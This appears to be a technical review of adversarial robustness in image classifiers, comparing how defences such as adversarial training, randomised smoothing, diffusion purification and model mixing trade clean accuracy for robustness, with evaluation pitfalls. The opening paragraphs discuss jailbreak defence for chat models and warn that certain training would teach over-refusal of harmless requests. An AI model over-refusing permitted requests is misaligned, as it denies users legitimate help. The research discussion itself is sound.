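A picture of a cat and its perturbed copy have the same correct label, so an image classifier can be trained to ignore the perturbation. Hu and colleagues call this label invariance. For chat models, they say, the aim is output safety, meaning that the model should not produce harmful text for any prompt. A defended chat model should refuse a harmful request in any wording but answer a harmless request that differs from it by only a few words. A consistency loss between a harmful request and its disguised version therefore makes sense, but applying one between a harmful request and a similar harmless one would teach the model to over-refuse.

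Chat models need special protection for ordinary behaviour because training on attacks alone does not limit their errors on harmless requests. In adversarial-only training on images, zero perturbation is one of the allowed attacks, so reducing the worst-case loss also limits the clean loss. A jailbreak with the attack removed is still a harmful request that the model should refuse, so the toward and away losses do not measure how it handles harmless requests. An image classifier that gave every picture the same label would also have a high adversarial loss, because the pictures come from different classes, whereas a chat model trained only on harmful requests can give the same refusal every time and be correct.

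Some requests have no single correct response. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of writing encryption functions, which can be used in security software or ransomware. They removed or changed such requests when they built HarmBench, so a model that learns to refuse from HarmBench data is trained on few of the requests whose harmful and legitimate uses are hardest to separate.

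## Clean accuracy across defence families

Image classifiers, unlike chat models, have a widely used benchmark, AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Results still depend on the network, training images and training schedule, so defences can be ranked against each other only if the same team trained them under the same conditions.

### Four ways of training one robust classifier

The table lists three sets of results separately. The first comes from Wang and colleagues' tests of Generalist, and the second from tests of RAAT by a different team whose first author is also named Wang. The third comes from the RobustBench leaderboard, where each network was trained by its own authors. None of the networks used extra data. "Points lost" is the gap to 94.78%, the leaderboard's clean accuracy for an undefended WRN-28-10.

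| Set and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Points lost | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist tests, WRN-32-10 | Adversarial-only | 87.32% | 7.5 | 46.11% |
| | Joint, equal weights | 89.27% | 5.5 | 44.81% |
| | Consistency loss (TRADES, β = 1) | 87.20% | 7.6 | 49.81% |
| | Two networks (Generalist) | 91.03% | 3.8 | 52.91% |
| RAAT tests, WRN-28-10 | Adversarial-only | 87.49% | 7.3 | 50.96% |
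| | Consistency loss (TRADES) | 85.35% | 9.4 | 51.88% |
| | Consistency loss (MART) | 82.78% | 12.0 | 50.89% |
| | Consistency loss (Cons-AT) | 86.90% | 7.9 | 50.83% |
| RobustBench, WRN-34-10 | Adversarial-only | 87.14% | 7.6 | 44.04% |
| | Consistency loss (TRADES) | 84.92% | 9.9 | 53.08% |
| | Two networks (LBGAT) | 88.22% | 6.6 | 52.86% |

The baseline fits the second set best because they share the same architecture. Cui and colleagues' undefended WRN-34-10 was about 1 point more accurate than this baseline, so the losses in the third set are probably about 1 point too low.

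Adversarial-only training lowered clean accuracy by 7.3 to 7.6 points in all three sets, although robust accuracy varied by almost 7 points. This agreement is partly luck, since Ye and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 only on adversarial images and measured 85.74% clean accuracy, 9 points below the same baseline, and 51.84% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Joint training lost 2 points less clean accuracy than adversarial-only training in the first set but was 1.3 points less robust. Friendly adversarial training (FAT), which weakens the training attack, had almost the same effect in the same experiment, reaching 89.65% clean accuracy and 44.73% under AutoAttack. With a ResNet-18, FAT beat joint training on both measures, with 87.72% and 43.14% against 87.34% and 40.06%. Adding clean images is therefore not the only way to recover clean accuracy, and may not be the best.

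The consistency losses differ more from each other than from the other families. In the second set, MART lost 4 points more clean accuracy than Cons-AT, with almost the same robustness. Clean accuracy also depends on the weight given to the loss. Generalist set β to 1 for TRADES, which favours clean accuracy more than the more usual value of 6.

### ImageNet at 4/255

Fewer teams have run these comparisons on ImageNet, where adversarial training takes far more computation. The ResNet-50 results below come from the Generalist paper and the vision transformer results from Rebuffi and colleagues. No network was trained on extra data.

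| Network and undefended accuracy | Training | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 76.06% | Adversarial-only, one-step attack | 55.62% | 20.4 | 26.24%, AutoAttack |
| | Adversarial-only, three-step attack | 64.02% | 12.0 | 34.96%, AutoAttack |
| | Two networks (Generalist) | 65.48% | 10.6 | 35.88%, AutoAttack |
| ViT-B16, 82.64% | Adversarial-only | 76.88% | 5.8 | 56.19%, PGD-40 |
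| | Joint, all parameters shared | 82.37% | 0.3 | None |
| | Joint, two tokens, robust mode | 77.69% | 5.0 | 49.87%, PGD-40 |

The ResNet-50 baseline is the undefended network from the NoFrost experiments, because the Generalist paper doesn't report one. The Generalist team tested on 5,000 images, so its method's 1.5-point lead in clean accuracy is a difference of 73 images. The transformer appears to lose much less clean accuracy than the ResNet, but the two teams used different training recipes, and PGD-40 is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

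The fully shared transformer lost almost no clean accuracy because it gained no robustness. Points lost mean little without the robust accuracy beside them.

### Randomised smoothing

Some defences don't train a single classifier on both clean and adversarial images. If they also lose clean accuracy, joint training can't have caused that loss.

Randomised smoothing is the simplest of them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it as a way to certify robustness in the ℓ2 norm. It works as follows:

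1. Train a classifier on pictures with random Gaussian noise added. No attack is involved.
2. At test time, make many noisy copies of the input, each with fresh noise of standard deviation σ.
3. Classify every copy and return the most common label.

If the winning label has probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 · 1.28 = 0.32. In practice the program estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

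More noise gives a larger radius but destroys more of the picture. Suppose each input is a single number, and class B occupies a strip 0.2 wide with class A on both sides. With σ = 0.25, even an input at the centre of the strip stays inside it only 31% of the time after noise is added. The majority vote therefore goes to class A, and the smoothed classifier gets every member of class B wrong, even if the underlying classifier is perfect. Noise also lowered the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18, though a network trained on noisy pictures would lose less.

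Smoothing has no row in the CIFAR-10 table because its guarantee is for the ℓ2 norm, while the table uses ℓ∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.25, all but about two in a trillion noisy copies would have to receive the same label. With σ = 1, only 96% would have to, but the standard deviation of the noise would equal the whole pixel range.

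Other certified defences work directly in the ℓ∞ norm. The one in the RobustBench list guarantees 32.24% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its accuracy under attack was 32.64%, so the guarantee is nearly exact. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, about 50 points below the WRN-28-10, but the network has only five layers, so the gap is not all due to the defence.

### Input purification

Purification cleans the image before an ordinary classifier is applied. The modern version uses a diffusion model, which is trained to generate images from noise by removing a little noise at a time. The defence adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, runs the diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result.

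In diffusion-based purification, the classifier never trains on adversarial images, and its decision boundary does not change. Clean accuracy can still fall because the added noise also hides real detail, which the diffusion model replaces with plausible content that may belong to another class. Adding less noise preserves more of the image but also more of the attack.

MagNet's reformers, an early form of purification, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 to 1.9 points when used without the detectors. Joint training played no part in that drop, but later attacks broke MagNet, so this result doesn't show how much an effective purifier would lower clean accuracy.

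Diffusion purification is also hard to compare with adversarial training. Its output for the same input varies between runs, so a single gradient may give the attacker a poor direction. A fair test has to average over many random draws and attack the purifier and classifier together. The RobustBench list has no diffusion purification entry at this budget.

### Mixing a clean and a robust classifier

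Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS keep two finished networks and combine their output probabilities. Despite its name, adaptive smoothing is not a form of randomised smoothing. The basic mixture is

p(x) = (1 − α) · p_clean(x) + α · p_robust(x)

where α is now the weight on the robust network. Assume that the clean network is certain of its answer, and that it is right on clean pictures and wrong on attacked ones. The result then depends on the robust network's margin, here the gap between its probabilities for the two competing labels. With α = 0.6, the robust network overrules the clean one if its margin is above 0.4/0.6 = 0.67.

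On an attacked picture, the robust network might give the right label a probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.05. That margin of 0.85 is large enough for the mixture to be right. On a clean picture of a cat, the robust network might wrongly give "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.3. The margin is only 0.2, so the clean network's output outweighs it and the mixture is right again. Mixing therefore works to the extent that the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

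Adaptive smoothing adds a small network that chooses α for each image. MixedNUTS instead transforms the robust network's logits to widen the difference in confidence, and needs no further training. Both robust components used 50 million synthetic images. The first row below is the leaderboard's matching WRN-70-16, probably the robust component in both mixtures.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
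|---|---|---|
| Robust WRN-70-16 alone | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adaptive smoothing, with a ResNet-152 | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS, with a ResNet-152 | 95.19% | 69.71% |

MixedNUTS gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.0 point of robustness. Both mixtures score above the 94.78% baseline, but this doesn't show that they lose no clean accuracy. The right comparison is with the ResNet-152 on its own, which the leaderboard doesn't list.

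Mixing is a weaker control than smoothing or purification. It leaves the clean network's weights unchanged, but the robust network was trained adversarially, and its confident mistakes carry over to the mixture. Some of the remaining loss in clean accuracy could therefore come from that training.

### More images and larger networks

The most accurate robust networks train on very large numbers of synthetic images. RobustBench does not count these as extra data, presumably because the generators were trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. Each block below comes from one paper, and the last column again uses the WRN-28-10 baseline.

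| Synthetic images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (2021) | PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% | 56.66% | 11.3 |
| | WRN-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% | 7.5 |
| | WRN-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% | 6.2 |
| | WRN-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.58% | 6.3 |
| 100 million (2021) | PreActResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% | 7.4 |
| | WRN-28-10 | 87.50% | 63.38% | 7.3 |
| | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 6.0 |
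| 20 million (2023) | WRN-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 2.3 |
| 50 million (2023) | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 1.5 |
| 300 million (2024) | WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 1.7 |
| | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.1 |

With 1 million images, moving from the smallest network to the WRN-28-10 added 3.8 points of clean accuracy, and the next step up added 1.2. Increasing the depth from 70 layers to 106 gave no further gain.

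Image quality seems to matter more than quantity. The 2023 paper, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a fifth as many images for its WRN-28-10 as the second 2021 paper, but clean accuracy was almost 5 points higher. The papers may also differ in other training details, so the generator may not account for the whole difference.

Extra real photographs have a similar effect. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has two WRN-70-16 entries on the leaderboard, one with 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy without extra data, and one with 91.10% and 65.87% with it. This fits Raghunathan and colleagues' view that much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from having too few examples.

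The last column makes the larger networks look better than they should, because their undefended counterparts would probably also beat 94.78%, particularly if trained with the same extra images. Extra images also helped the undefended network in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment.

The WRN-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, which topped the leaderboard in April, appears to have the best combination of clean and robust accuracy known in late 2026, at 93.68% and 73.71% respectively. The two mixtures have higher clean accuracy but are at least 4 points less robust, so no listed classifier beats the WRN-94-16 on both measures.

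### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Developers can also start from a network that already classifies clean images well and train it on adversarial ones. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) asked whether changing only a few weights would preserve what the network had already learned.

They noticed that when a pretrained ViT-B trains on adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures, 5% of the weights receive 67.7% of the total gradient. Their method, SAFT, spends one pass through the data measuring each weight's average gradient size on adversarial pictures. It then trains only the 5% with the largest values, chosen from the attention and feed-forward layers, and freezes the rest. One would expect this to preserve clean accuracy, but it did the opposite:

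| Share of weights selected | Clean accuracy | Points lost | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before adversarial training) | 96.26% | – | 0.00% |
| 1% | 81.51% | 14.8 | 40.82% |
| 3% | 81.56% | 14.7 | 41.20% |
| 5% | 82.55% | 13.7 | 41.61% |
| 7% | 82.66% | 13.6 | 41.68% |
| 100% | 85.04% | 11.2 | 41.16% |

Training 1% of the weights gave almost all the robustness, but clean accuracy was highest when every weight could change. The drop in clean accuracy therefore does not come mainly from overwriting weights that clean classification needs. The paper attributes it to frozen weights leaving the network less room to fit clean images. SAFT still did better than LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights and reached 79.51% clean and 38.63% robust accuracy.

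The clean and adversarial objectives evidently depend on many of the same weights. Setting the 5% of weights that SAFT ranks highest to zero in the fully trained network cut accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. SAFT's selection also has a 31% overlap with the 5% of weights that have the largest gradients on clean images, about six times what chance would give.

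Changing the loss function had a larger effect than freezing weights. With every weight trainable, TRADES lost 10.0 points of clean accuracy and MART lost 20.4, compared with 11.2 for adversarial-only training. MART was about 3.5 points more robust than the other two. With TRADES, SAFT had slightly higher clean accuracy than full training (87.00% versus 86.24%) and slightly lower robustness.

Full adversarial fine-tuning lowered the ViT-B's clean accuracy by about 22 points on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, twice the drop on CIFAR-10. Ordinary pretraining gives a network a good start on clean images, but in these experiments adversarial training still undid much of that benefit.

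### Weak attacks

A defence that gives no protection can easily have high clean accuracy. One entry near the bottom of the RobustBench list has 0.26% robust accuracy but 93.79% clean accuracy, slightly higher than the top entry's. Another has 0.00% robust accuracy and 91.03% clean accuracy.

Evaluating with weak attacks also changes the ranking of methods that do work. In the RAAT experiments with ResNet-18, MART had the highest accuracy of the four baselines under PGD-10 (53.61%) but the lowest under AutoAttack (46.70%).

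Even AutoAttack can be too weak. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Robust accuracy of the original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the WRN-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWRN-70-16 | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
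| Stable neural ODE, on a WRN-70-16 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Each of these three defences adds a component to an adversarially trained network. Under the best known attack, all three are less robust than the original network, although under AutoAttack they seem more robust, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the features, which disrupts the gradient. The best known attack on it replaces this step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For the neural ODE, the best known attack combines AutoAttack with adversarial examples made against the original network.

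Testing with a single perturbation budget and norm also covers only one kind of attack. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst of the attacks was below random guessing.

### Choosing the branch after knowing the input

A network with separate normalisation layers can look far better than it is if the tester uses the clean branch for clean images and the adversarial branch for attacked ones. Combining the best score from each branch of Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 would make the network appear robust with no loss of clean accuracy, although neither branch achieves both scores.

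A detector could choose the branch for each image, but an attacker could then try to fool the detector too. A fair test applies the same procedure to every input and attacks the whole system, including the detector. Adaptive smoothing should be tested the same way, since it uses an extra network to set the weight given to each classifier.

### Choosing the saved network on test data

Robust accuracy rises and falls during training, so researchers usually keep the best saved version of a network. If they choose it using the test images, the reported score is partly luck. On 10,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the best of 20 independent scores would be about 0.9 points too high on average. Scores from saved versions of one network are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still larger than many of the differences between methods.

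Ye and colleagues chose their networks this way for every method. That makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the bias, since a method whose accuracy fluctuates more gains more from the choice. The rule also affects clean accuracy, because clean and robust accuracy may peak at different points in training.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses a better procedure, choosing the network by PGD-10 accuracy on separate validation images and then running AutoAttack on the full test set. The paper studies fast adversarial training, in which a network can suddenly lose all its robustness partway through. The basic method failed in half of its runs, while a version with a safeguard succeeded in all four and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. If the paper had reported only the successful runs, the basic method would have looked just as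 reliable.
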